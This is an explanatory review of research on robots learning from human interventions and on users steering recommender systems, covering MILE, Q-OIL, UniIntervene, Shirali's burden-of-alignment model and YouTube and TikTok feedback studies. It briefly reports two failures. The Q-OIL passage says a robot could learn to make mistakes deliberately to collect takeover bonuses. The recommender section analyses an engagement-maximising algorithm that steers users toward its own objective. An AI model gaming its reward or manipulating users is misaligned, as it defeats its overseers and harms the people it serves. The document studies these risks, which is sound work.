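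Ten people aged 20 to 28 then supervised the same arm, first for five runs in one batch and then for five rounds of two runs each. They chose how often to intervene, and did so in about 30 to 40 per cent of steps. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicts no intervention. That rule is right 60 to 70 per cent of the time at these rates, so it isn't a demanding standard. Most participants rated MILE's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

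*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) objects that Korkmaz and Bıyık did not check whether their model, MILE, reflects how people decide to intervene. The user study only partly answers this objection, because a formula can predict when people intervene without describing why. MILE also accounts only for the present moment, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Recordings in *Q-OIL* are evidence against models of this kind.

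Each participant trained their own copy of the robot, so in principle MILE learns an individual's preferences. But the block fits through only one hole, so participants had little room to differ in what they wanted. They were also in control for about a third of the time, whereas the dishwasher's owner intervenes once a week and would take about three months to provide 12 interventions. The robot could learn from the times she doesn't intervene only if its designer had a good idea of how much she minds getting up.

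### Making one intervention cover several mistakes

A robot often repeats a mistake moments after a person corrects it, so the person has to step in again. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reduces the need for repeated corrections by applying each correction to situations the robot hasn't reached yet.

One system forecasts where the robot will be over the next 10 steps, about one second, if it repeats its current action. It draws this path on a screen, in red if the path leads to a crash. The driver no longer has to imagine what the car will do, so the display largely replaces the mental model that MILE tries to infer. The display also makes supervising less tiring.

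An early takeover creates a gap in the data. If the driver steers away from a parked van while it is still some distance off, the car never sees how to steer when the van is close. Cai and colleagues fill the gap with the forecast. Suppose the car was going straight and the driver steered left. For the current situation and each of the next L predicted ones, the system records that she prefers steering left to going straight. Training then reduces

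−ln S( β ln π(a_h | s̃) − β ln π(a_n | s̃) )

Here s̃ is a recorded situation, a_h is the driver's action, a_n is the robot's rejected action and β is a constant. S is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy makes the driver's action more likely relative to the rejected one. A second loss trains the policy to copy what she did while in control.

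The driver never said what she would do in the predicted situations. Steering gently left is right when the van is 20 metres away, too weak at 5 metres, and wrong once the car has passed it. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a small enough β, the gap in performance between the person and the robot is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε is the error left over from training. The term δ_dist measures how far the recorded situations differ from those the robot gets into, and it shrinks as L grows. The term δ_pref measures how far the copied preferences differ from what the person would really want, and it grows with L. The best L is a compromise between the two.

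In simulated driving, the best value of L was four steps, or 0.4 seconds. Success rose as L increased from two to four, then levelled off and eventually fell. Cai and colleagues also used four steps for a robot arm wiping a table, and six for one fitting a metal ring over a peg. An intervention in these tasks can therefore stand for well under a second of further behaviour. If a person grabs a dishwasher robot's arm, the robot might apply that correction to the rest of the same movement, but the method gives it no reason to apply the correction to the next glass, or to the same glass next week.

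Five students with driving licences tested Cai and colleagues' method in the driving simulator. After 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes, the trained car completed 76 per cent of test drives, compared with 46 per cent for the best competing method and 95 per cent for the human drivers. The students controlled the car for 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900 for that competitor. Expert Intervention Learning, the method by Spencer and colleagues, needed 6,900 steps of human control and completed 1 per cent of drives. It treats the absence of an intervention as approval, while Cai and colleagues' method infers nothing from it.

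How much the new method reduces expert control depends on the task. With simulated experts, the table-wiping arm needed 200 steps of expert control, compared with 2,300 for the best competitor, and succeeded more often. On the ring task, the new method needed almost as many steps as the best competitor (48,000 against 49,000), but its success rate was 51 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the competitor.

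Another set of tests shows why the method records comparisons. When Cai and colleagues had the car copy the driver's action in the predicted situations, it completed 36 per cent of drives, compared with 42 per cent without any predicted situations and 81 per cent with the full method. A comparison such as "more to the left than you were going" stays true for a little longer than the driver's exact steering angle, which is out of date almost at once.

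The students were told to put safety first and then to guide the car towards their own driving preferences. Cai and colleagues measured whether the car reached its destination and how far it got, so their results don't show whether each student's car ended up driving the way they liked.

Comparisons also help when the person's corrections are crude. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, trained a robot arm to move a sandbag. The operator normally guided the arm back close to the right path, but in one test only moved it somewhere safe, which takes less precision. The success rate of a method that partly copies the operator fell from 66 to 30 per cent, while that of Mo and colleagues' method, which moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one, fell from 68 to 52 per cent.

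The method gives a correction less weight when the robot's own action scores as well on the task reward. This protects the robot from clumsy corrections, but it could also give too little weight to a preference that the reward leaves out. If the reward only records whether the sandbag arrived, for example, the robot could discount corrections from an owner who wants it set down gently.

### A model that intervenes in the person's place

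In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) go further and train a model to do most of the intervening. They argue that the main burden of supervising robots in training comes from attempts that are safe but make no progress, so a person has to step in.

Their model estimates how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and watches how this value V changes over the last eight steps. It computes a risk score

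R = (1 − V) Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the change in V that occurred i steps ago. The score is positive when progress has been slower than 0.005 per step and negative when it has been faster. If V has been stuck at 0.4 for all eight steps, R is about 0.017. If V has reached 0.4 by rising 0.01 per step, R is about −0.017. The factor 1 − V makes the model more patient near the end of a task.

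When the model detects a stall, it searches a memory of earlier runs for one with a similar situation and retrieves a more advanced state that the robot reached later in that run. A second policy then steers the arm towards that state. The robot learns from these machine-made corrections as well as from human ones.

Deng and colleagues added the model to HIL-SERL and trained a real arm on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. For the towel, which needed the most help, it fell from 49.8 to 24.1 per cent. The average success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but that is only seven more successes in 100 test runs (20 per task), so the evidence that the model reduces human work is stronger than the evidence that it improves results.

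The model's estimates of progress depend on how Deng and colleagues defined success. For the towel, they required the target shape with aligned edges. They trained the model on recorded runs, labelling each step of a successful run by the fraction of the run's time that had passed, so the halfway point counts as half finished. Every step of a failed run counts as zero, even if the robot did most of the task well.

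Deng and colleagues generated the examples of when to intervene with rules, rather than taking them from people's decisions. The rules search the value curve for a steady decline, a plateau or a sudden drop, and the recovery targets are high points on the same curve. The model therefore reflects the researchers' definition of success and the routes that earlier successful runs happened to take, and it hasn't learned what would make a particular person intervene.

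This hardly matters for a memory module, because everyone wants it fully in its slot, but people may want a towel folded differently. If the recorded runs fold it in half and its owner wants it in thirds, the value rises as the robot folds it in half, and the model makes no correction. If she takes over and starts folding it in thirds, the value may stall, and once she lets go, the model could steer the robot back towards a half-fold. Her takeovers would still train the robot's policy, but the progress estimate is frozen during this training and the memory comes from earlier runs. Nobody has tested this case, but it follows from how the parts work together. When the model steps in where she would have, it saves her effort, but the robot loses a chance to learn how she would have done it.

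Deng and colleagues reserve human takeover for unsafe and unfamiliar situations. The successor, *UniIntervene++*, trains the intervening agent while the robot practices instead of beforehand. This could make the agent more responsive to the particular person involved, depending on what the agent learns from.

In *AutoIntervene* (2026), the machine decides when to hand control to a human operator and when to take it back by checking how well supported the robot's proposed actions are. The operator makes the correction. An owner who folded the towel in thirds during a handover would at least get her method into the training data. But she would have to wait for the machine to hand over control, and it may never do so if the robot confidently folds towels in half.

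## When people actually step in

Each of these methods relies on an assumption about what makes a person intervene. The simulated supervisor in RLIF reacted to single bad actions, MILE compares the action a person would take with the one she expects from the robot, and Deng and colleagues wrote rules for recognising a stall. Two studies from November 2026 tested such assumptions against recordings of people correcting robots.

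### Eight people and a robot that gets stuck

For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. The supervisors watched the arm on two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. Over the 24 runs, a person was in control for about 40,000 of about 200,000 steps.

To judge each moment, the researchers trained a skilled reference policy for every task and used its values. V\*(s) is the value of situation s if the robot acts well from then on. The only reward comes from finishing the task, so V\* is in effect a count of the steps that remain:

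V\*(s) ≈ γᵈ

Here d is the smallest number of steps to the goal. With γ = 0.99, a situation 20 steps from the goal is worth 0.82, and one 40 steps away is worth 0.67.

People tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress, meaning that V\* had levelled off or fallen over the last several steps. This was true of every participant and every task. People did not seem to be reacting to single bad actions, because compared with the best available action, the robot's action just before a takeover was worth nearly the same as its action at other times.

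This is good evidence against a rule based only on the present action, but it doesn't show what people react to instead. They may tolerate each small delay and lose patience as the delays add up. They may also object to one bad action, such as dropping an object, but take a moment to respond, by which time the action is over and only the fall in V\* remains. Some takeovers followed a plateau with no sudden drop, so impatience probably explains at least those.

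The experiment's set-up may also have contributed to this finding. The researchers briefed participants on an intervention protocol, and describe them as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the briefing mentioned progress, the finding partly reflects the instructions. Also, nothing in the simulation could break or get hurt, so participants never had to react immediately to danger the way a driver would.

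Evidence from a real robot arm supports this. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* trained a network to predict, from the arm's past motion, whether and when people would correct it. The network did better with seven features of the motion than with path efficiency alone. Removing the feature that measured whether the arm was heading straight for the goal made predictions worse, while removing the distance to the goal mostly improved them. People seem to have paid more attention to whether the robot was getting closer than to how far it still had to go.

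### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each human action by dividing the number of steps left after it by the number left after the best action. The best action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Actions during interventions averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 in full human demonstrations. In 30.1 per cent of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from the goal than it started.

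These scores probably exaggerate how bad the corrections were. One action lasts a fraction of a second and can rarely triple the time left, except very close to the goal. The reference policy's values may also be unreliable for actions it never takes. And the score measures only speed, so a person who moves an object slowly because she wants it handled gently looks like a poor teacher.

The human corrections also differed from what the robots learned to do. In the same situations, the trained robot's action had at least as high a value as the person's, although both usually succeeded at the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to different solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. That explanation is plausible for tasks that reward only the end result, but the comparison of values doesn't prove it.

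The effort a person puts into a correction is a poor predictor of its quality. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, corrections that took more physical effort were only slightly more precise, with a rank correlation of at most 0.18 in each of six conditions.

What people can see matters more. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that drew the robot's next 1.5 seconds of motion in the room, so they could step in before an error. People who step in after an error first have to undo it, and a robot that learns from them may make the same recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. Robots trained on the early corrections made about a tenth as many of these needless recoveries.

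On four tasks, early corrections also raised success rates from 16–48 per cent to 40–68 per cent when the training method compared each correction with the motion the person had rejected. They gave no consistent advantage when the robot copied them instead. Mixing early and late corrections reduced the comparison method's success rates to 0–20 per cent but improved copying. Each figure comes from 25 test runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the drop with mixed corrections is too large to dismiss. Whether a correction helps or harms evidently depends on when the person made it and on the assumptions about it built into the training method.

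### A rule based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a simple model of the supervisor. The chance that she steps in at time t is

α if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

where k is how far back she looks and δ is the least progress she accepts. They fitted one set of numbers to all participants and tasks, which gave k = 9 steps, δ = −0.158 and α of about 0.6. Because δ is negative, the fitted rule reacts to a setback and ignores a mere plateau. On the scale above, a robot 20 steps from the goal would have to slip back to about 41 steps.

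They then tested the rule on recordings they had held back.

| Rule for predicting interventions | Predictions that were right | Interventions it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's current action is bad | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. The figures imply that it predicted an intervention at about 29 per cent of moments. People stepped in at 17.5 per cent of those moments and about 4.6 per cent of the others, so an intervention was nearly four times as likely after a setback. Not intervening was only 1.16 times as likely without a setback as after one, so a single moment without an intervention is weak evidence that the person was satisfied with the robot's progress.

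A model that predicts individual interventions poorly can still be useful for comparing learning methods. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, in 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates. Simulated supervisors who followed the progress rule produced the same ranking. Simulated supervisors who reacted to single actions made HG-DAgger look too good, and those who intervened at random did the same for HIL-SERL. With the real supervisors, HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. RLIF's earlier strong results came mostly from tests with a simulated supervisor who judged single actions, though RLIF also had far more practice in those tests.

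Two rankings of six methods would match exactly by chance one time in 720. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the methods are, two of the six were versions of the researchers' own method, and the researchers didn't try MILE's formula as a simulated supervisor.

### Corrections as hints

Since corrections are rough and may aim at a different solution, Teegavarapu and colleagues use them as suggestions about what to try. Their method, also called Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus b for every step that the person controls. It trains two estimates of action value towards these targets:

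- the task estimate: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′);
- the optimistic estimate: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′), with b left out when the robot is in control.

The robot learns to choose actions that score well on the optimistic estimate and, to a small degree, copies the person's actions. Both targets use the task estimate for all later steps, so a bonus raises only the value of the step that received it.

With a single estimate, the robot could learn to make mistakes on purpose, because a mistake that brings the person in could seem more valuable than finishing the task. If b is 0.1 and a takeover lasts 20 steps, the bonuses are worth about 1.8 when the takeover begins, while the reward for finishing the task is 1. In simulation, a single estimate failed when the bonus was large, while the version with two estimates worked with any bonus from 0.01 to 0.5.

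On three tasks with a real robot arm, including unbuttoning a shirt, success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with other methods, and human effort was almost 30 per cent lower. One person supervised all of this training. Two harder tasks used a pair of arms and a large pretrained policy.

| Task | Method | Success | Share of training under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Q-OIL | 50% | 18.1% |
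| | Copying plus task reward | 0% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans into a beaker | Q-OIL | 70% | 10.7% |
| | Copying plus task reward | 30% | 23.8% |

The coffee results come from only ten test runs per method. When a simulated supervisor made perfect corrections, most of the methods did well, so Q-OIL's advantage is mainly in handling imperfect corrections.

The bonus matters less as interventions become rarer, so the task reward determines the final behaviour. This protects the robot from clumsy teaching but, as with Mo and colleagues' weighting, it may also discard preferences that the reward leaves out. If an owner wants her dishes stacked in a particular way, her corrections would speed up training and then lose most of their influence.

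### The seconds before a correction

In Wang and Fitzgerald's data, 120 people each watched a real robot arm make 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour, and could grab the arm at any time. The recordings contain 3,585 corrections, but most came in the last tenth of the arm's planned motion, when little behaviour remained to compare. Wang and Fitzgerald used only the 876 earlier ones, so their results describe about a quarter of the corrections.

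They converted each correction into comparisons between moments and trained a value function V to agree with them. In their model, a person prefers moment x to moment y with probability

Φ( (V(x) − V(y)) / 0.1 )

A gap of 0.1 therefore means an 84 per cent chance of preferring x. The corrected path counts as better than the planned one, either on average or at each of 30 matched points. For the time before the intervention, they tested two hypotheses:

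- steady decline: V falls at every step until the person intervenes;
- peak and drop: V rises up to some moment and then falls until the person intervenes.

The steady-decline hypothesis draws on research suggesting that people monitor behaviour continuously and act once deviations have built up. The peak-and-drop hypothesis draws on the peak-end rule, according to which people give extra weight to the most striking moments when they judge something. If the arm carries a red circle towards the red hole and then swerves to the green one, the approach counts in the arm's favour under peak-and-drop, while under steady decline every moment counts as worse than the one before. The recordings don't show when a peak occurred, so the algorithm estimates it for each correction, refits V, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

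Wang and Fitzgerald tested how well each value function could find the goal and predict when the correction would come. The goal error in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferred and true goal locations, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Source of the comparisons | Goal error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected against planned path, on average | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected against planned path, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
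| Peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| Steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |

Steady decline did better than peak and drop on both tests, perhaps because of how the experiment worked. When the arm was going to fail, its plan sent it toward the wrong place from the start, which fits a steady decline. A dishwasher robot that does everything right until it reaches for the space beside the cast-iron pan is closer to peak and drop, and the experiment had few cases like that.

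The order of events was informative. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the values in time, forecasts got worse for every model except the point-by-point one, which had learned only from what happened after the intervention. Comparing neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing every earlier moment with every later one. A correction seems to show that things were getting worse at the time, more than how the person would rank the whole motion.

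A combined model, which used steady decline for the time before the intervention and the point-by-point comparison for the time after, did well on both tests. It clearly outperformed a version of MILE that Wang and Fitzgerald had adapted to learn values instead of policies, so the result is stronger evidence against MILE's assumptions than against the method Korkmaz and Bıyık built. Every motion in the test ended in a correction, so the model estimates how soon a correction will come when one is certain to come, but not whether a person would intervene at all.

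### Misreading the trigger

A learner that assumes the wrong trigger misinterprets both interventions and silence. Suppose the dishwasher robot holds a wine glass motionless above the rack. Each second adds 0.5 to its owner's annoyance, and she gets up in the ninth second, when the total passes 4, her cost of intervening. A learner given this cost but assuming that she judges one action at a time will infer that the ninth second alone annoyed her by more than 4, over eight times the true figure. It will also infer that she found the first eight seconds acceptable, when she was losing patience.

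The centaur machine would do even worse, because it would have no candidates left. It rules out every candidate person who doesn't match the owner's behaviour, and no one-step candidate tolerates an action eight times and then overrides the identical action. RLIF is less exposed to this error because a stop also lowers the value of the actions that led up to it.

The opposite assumption causes errors too. If the owner stops the robot because of one sudden bad move, a learner that expects a steady decline will mark down the careful carrying that came before. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressFlip*, take this assumption a long way. They divide a long task into stages and treat everything from the start of the current stage to the takeover as failure. They don't assume how bad the failure was, since a robot may have stalled, taken a detour or gone backwards. If Δ is the predicted progress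 between two moments in that stretch, training reduces

max(0, Δ + m)

where m is a small positive margin. The loss is zero once the predicted progress is below −m, however far below.

Gu and colleagues treat each step a person takes after taking over as normal progress, although *Q-OIL* reports that nearly a third of human-controlled stretches lost progress. Their robots still did well, and one cleared a table in 90 per cent of tests, compared with 6.7 per cent for plain copying. Even if the labels are wrong about many individual moments, they may be good enough on average, particularly if the operators are skilled.

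Operators may stay silent for reasons that no rule based on the robot's actions would capture. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a protocol that tells operators not to intervene when the robot first goes badly off course, so that it can explore until time runs out. A learner that treated this silence as approval would count the worst behaviour in the data as good. Operators can't follow the protocol strictly, according to the paper, so even someone who knows the rules can't be sure what a particular silence means.

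When people step in also depends on how well the robot has performed. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* compared an arm that aimed for the right hole in 75 per cent of attempts with one that did so in 25 per cent. When the motion was easy to follow, people corrected the better arm about a second earlier than the worse one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and wait longer. They also interrupted 9.8 per cent of the better arm's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0 per cent of the worse arm's. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard. If so, an owner may begin to correct small faults as her robot improves, and a learning algorithm that assumes a fixed threshold for correction would treat them as large ones.

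Neither of the two main studies varied the intervention cost. Participants in *Q-OIL* sat at the controls, and those in Wang and Fitzgerald's data stood next to the arm with nothing else to do. An owner on the sofa would presumably let a stall go on much longer, but these recordings don't show how much longer.

### A value function that fits strangers

Wang and Fitzgerald also tested their models on people whose corrections were not used in training. The combined model and the steady-decline model did not do significantly worse on either test. The adapted version of MILE became worse at finding the goal, and the point-by-point model became worse at forecasting.

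What people share carries over to strangers. This is useful to a robot's makers because a new robot could arrive with a reasonable idea of what will prompt its owner to step in. The result is evidence that corrections can produce a good prior based on a typical person.

The experiment shows little about how people differ, because it gave them hardly any room to differ. Everyone had to match shapes to holes of the same colour and believed that their bonus depended on the robot's success. The training also pushed V towards the assigned goal, and the forecasts took that goal as given. Nobody in the data wanted to put the red circle in the green hole, so no model could have learned from it to recognise someone who did.

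People who want the same thing can also differ in when they step in. Researchers could test for this by checking whether a model fitted to one person predicts that person's interventions better than a shared model does. Neither study made this comparison. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted one rule to all eight participants, and Wang and Fitzgerald had about seven usable corrections per person, probably too few to fit a model to each person.

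*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* measured how individual users intervened while working with a web agent. For each user, it recorded how often they intervened, how far into the task they did so, how much of the work they then did, and whether they gave control back to the agent. A learner could use these measurements to avoid mistaking a person who rarely steps in for one who is easily pleased.

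## The effort of steering a recommender system

A person supervising a robot can correct it by grabbing its arm. A user of a music or video app can skip a recommendation or press "Not interested", but the app infers her preferences mostly from what she plays and for how long. If she lets a song run, the app usually treats that as evidence that she likes it, even if she did so only because she found it hard to switch off.

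Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead a user with inconsistent preferences has to plan before correcting the algorithm is worth the effort.

### The game between user and algorithm

In one of Shirali's examples, a person opens a music app to hear calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The model divides her into a deliberate side ("system 2"), which decides whether to play what the app recommends, and an impulsive side ("system 1"), which decides how long she keeps listening. The algorithm maximises listening time.

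Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, but that she listens to 10 songs in a row when the app plays calm music and 20 when it plays the singer. These numbers are invented. Each step of the game then runs as follows:

1. The algorithm recommends calm music or the singer.
2. Her deliberate side accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she gets nothing in this step.
3. If she accepts, she receives the reward, and her impulsive side determines how long she listens.
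4. The algorithm updates its beliefs about what type of user she is, based on whether she accepted, and makes its next recommendation.

A type describes what someone wants during one session, so a person's type may change from one session to the next. At the start, the algorithm knows only how common each type is. The users commit to a strategy and the algorithm responds as well as it can, which economists call a Stackelberg game. Shirali assumes that the platform has enough data to know how each type behaves.

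If she always accepts the singer, the algorithm gains nothing by playing anything else, even if it can predict her preferences exactly, because the singer brings in 20 songs and calm music only 10. To change this, she has to accept the singer less than half the time.

### How far ahead she has to plan

Whether she needs to plan depends on what the other users want. Suppose each type refuses the other's music. The algorithm will then learn her type from her first response, so it opens with whichever music brings in more listening on average. If a share p of users want calm music, calm music brings in 10p and the singer brings in 20(1 − p). The algorithm opens with calm music only if more than two-thirds of users want it, so if 60 per cent do, everyone still hears the singer first.

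When the algorithm opens with the singer, she can accept every time and get 8 per step, or refuse once, get nothing in that step and get 10 in every later one. If she discounts the future by a factor γ per step, accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so she refuses if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps she takes into account. The main theorem implies that, when other users set the default against her, she refuses only if

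1/(1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

where r_b is the reward from what she really wants and r_a is the reward from the tempting alternative. The right-hand side is the burden of alignment. In this example, it is 10/2, or 5 steps.

A user with a horizon of 4 steps values accepting at 32 and refusing at 30, so she accepts. The algorithm cannot distinguish her from someone who wants the singer, and it keeps playing the singer. She receives 800 over 100 steps, but would have received 990 if she had refused once. Shirali describes this outcome as the algorithm aligning the user with its own objective.

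Steering takes the most planning when the alternatives are close in value. If the singer were worth 9.5, the user would have to plan 20 steps ahead, even though she would lose only 0.5 per step by giving in. She would need to plan only 2 steps ahead if the singer were worth 5.

The user accepts a loss now because she expects her correction to last, like the thermostat owner who expects her setting to last ten days. But Shirali's algorithm needs only one refusal to identify her. If it needed ten in a row, the same comparison would require a horizon of about 45 steps.

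The model also assumes that her deliberate side fully controls whether she accepts. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) shows why this matters, using an economic model in which a tempted person chooses whatever has the highest sum of considered value and temptation. Someone who picks cake over salad may value the salad at 5 and the cake at 1, with temptation adding 6 to the cake. Or she may value the cake at 7 and feel no temptation. She makes the same choice in both cases, but considers a different food better for her in each. Milli proves that no number of such choices can reveal what a person wants on reflection. Asking her in advance which menu she would rather face helps, because preferring a restaurant without desserts reveals that they tempt her.

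A user's refusal to start a video is informative in Shirali's model because it comes from the side of her that isn't tempted. If starting a video is as impulsive as continuing to watch it, she will rarely refuse, and the algorithm will have little evidence of what she wants.

### Adding a button

Shirali then gives the user a button that signals disinterest. Pressing it costs her a little effort, c, and has no direct benefit, but the algorithm can see that she pressed it. If the cost is low enough for her to use the button, the planning condition becomes

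1/(1 − γ) > [r_b − (r_a × L_b/L_a − c)] / (r_b − r_a)

where L_a and L_b are the average times she spends on the tempting item and on the one she wants. With c = 1, the burden falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

The button helps because it lets her show her type without refusing the singer outright. She can press it and still accept the singer just under half the time, so her first step is worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0.

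| Cost of pressing the button | Value of the step in which she signals | Planning needed |
|---|---|---|
| No button | 0 | 5 steps |
| 0 | 4 | 3 steps |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 steps |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 steps |
| More than 4 | 0 (she refuses instead) | 5 steps |

Pressing the button would not be enough if she still accepted the singer every time, because the algorithm would learn what she wanted but play the singer anyway. The button therefore helps least when the temptation is strongest. If the singer kept her listening for 100 songs instead of 20, even a press that took 1 unit of effort would not be worthwhile. If the platform always acted on the button press, she could listen to the singer once, press the button and get calm music from then on, which would require planning only 1.5 steps ahead.

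### When a cost makes a signal credible

In Shirali's model, a button that takes less effort to press is always better, so the result is compatible with the view that effort only harms learning. The benefit comes from giving users a separate way to object that is easier for them than giving up the music. Effort isn't needed to make the signal credible, because nobody has a reason to press the button dishonestly, since a fan of the singer who pressed it would only get music she likes less.

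Requiring effort can make a signal more credible when people with weak objections would otherwise send it too. Suppose one user would accept up to 5 units of effort to get rid of a topic, and another would accept only 1. If pressing the button takes no effort, both users press it and the platform cannot tell how strongly each of them objects. If it takes 2 units, only the first user presses it, so a press indicates a strong objection. If it takes 6, neither does. The effort required has to fall between the two users' limits, and even then the platform learns nothing from the user with the milder objection. Losing that information may be acceptable if one press removes a whole topic, but not if it only moves a video down the list.

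In Shirali's model, the level of effort at which a user stops signalling her preferences depends on how far ahead she plans. A user with a horizon of 4 steps presses the button if the effort is below 2 and accepts whatever the algorithm plays if it is above 2. A user with a horizon of 6 steps keeps pressing until the effort reaches 4, then starts refusing what the algorithm plays, so the algorithm still learns what she wants. A button that takes a lot of effort to press therefore silences mainly the people who plan least, who also most need an easy way to object.

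### Whether people plan ahead

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adapt their behaviour to influence later recommendations. They asked 750 participants to listen to songs on a custom music player, and told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. In a second listening session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those who read that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it learned mainly from listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed how people behaved, so they were probably not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

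Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so the platform wouldn't recommend too much of it, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. A platform that treats every skipped song as a dislike will infer the wrong preferences for these users.

The experiment is good evidence that many people plan ahead to some extent, but it doesn't measure how many steps ahead they plan. The participants also had an advantage over most users, because the researchers told them which signals mattered.

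### Whether the buttons work

In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy non-profit, published a study of YouTube based on data from 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains that participants installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each participant to a group, which determined whether a click sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs, each containing a rejected video and a later recommendation, to see whether YouTube was still recommending similar videos.

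On YouTube, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. "Dislike" prevented 12 per cent and "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*.

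Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, obtained a very different result for "Not interested". Their simulated users watched 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic, then tried to clear it from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage removed 88 per cent of such recommendations on average, more than any other method. However, no method significantly reduced the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

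Persistence probably explains much of the difference. The simulated users repeatedly applied one strategy to one topic. Mozilla's volunteers rejected all kinds of videos and otherwise used YouTube as they liked, so they may have kept watching videos similar to the ones they had rejected. The studies also measured different things, since Liu and colleagues tracked a whole topic and Mozilla looked for videos similar to a particular rejected one. Together, the results suggest that the button can work well for someone who uses it consistently, but that few people benefit that much.

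In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that 44 per cent did not know the "Not interested" button existed. We therefore can't infer anything about these users' preferences from the fact that they don't press it. Of those who knew about it, 82.8 per cent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

Mozilla also tested whether people give more feedback when it is easier to do so. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the extension's button took one. People who saw the new button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who didn't. This difference was not statistically significant, because a few participants gave far more feedback than the rest. Among people who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and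 the difference was significant. This is direct evidence from real users that a small change to the interface produces much more feedback, although the new button was also easier to notice, so the saved click may not explain the whole increase.

### Skipping and pressing on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, compared skipping videos with pressing "Not interested" on TikTok, whose main feed relies heavily on what people watch. They trained an account to receive cooking videos, then copied it by replaying its viewing history on new accounts. Two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two pressed "Not interested".

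Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for the accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16 per cent for those that skipped them and 4.75 per cent for those that pressed the button. The accounts in the last group pressed it about ten times each, and their share of cooking videos was not significantly different from that of an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. The skipping accounts each passed over about 32 cooking videos and still received more, so it takes far more than the single refusal in Shirali's model to stop TikTok recommending a topic.

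In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiments, the accounts that pressed the button watched each video on the topic before pressing it. An algorithm that only maximised viewing time, as in Shirali's model, would keep recommending videos that a user always watches. But TikTok usually recommended fewer videos on the topic, so its algorithm appears to treat the button partly as an instruction. For a user who can't resist a video but can press a button afterwards, this is much better than the model predicts. She still has to find the button, which TikTok places in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

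The main experiments covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Pressing the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. Some accounts then went back to watching videos on the topic. Of the 15 accounts that had skipped, 11 soon received significantly more of these videos than matching accounts that kept skipping, as did 5 of the 15 that had pressed the button.

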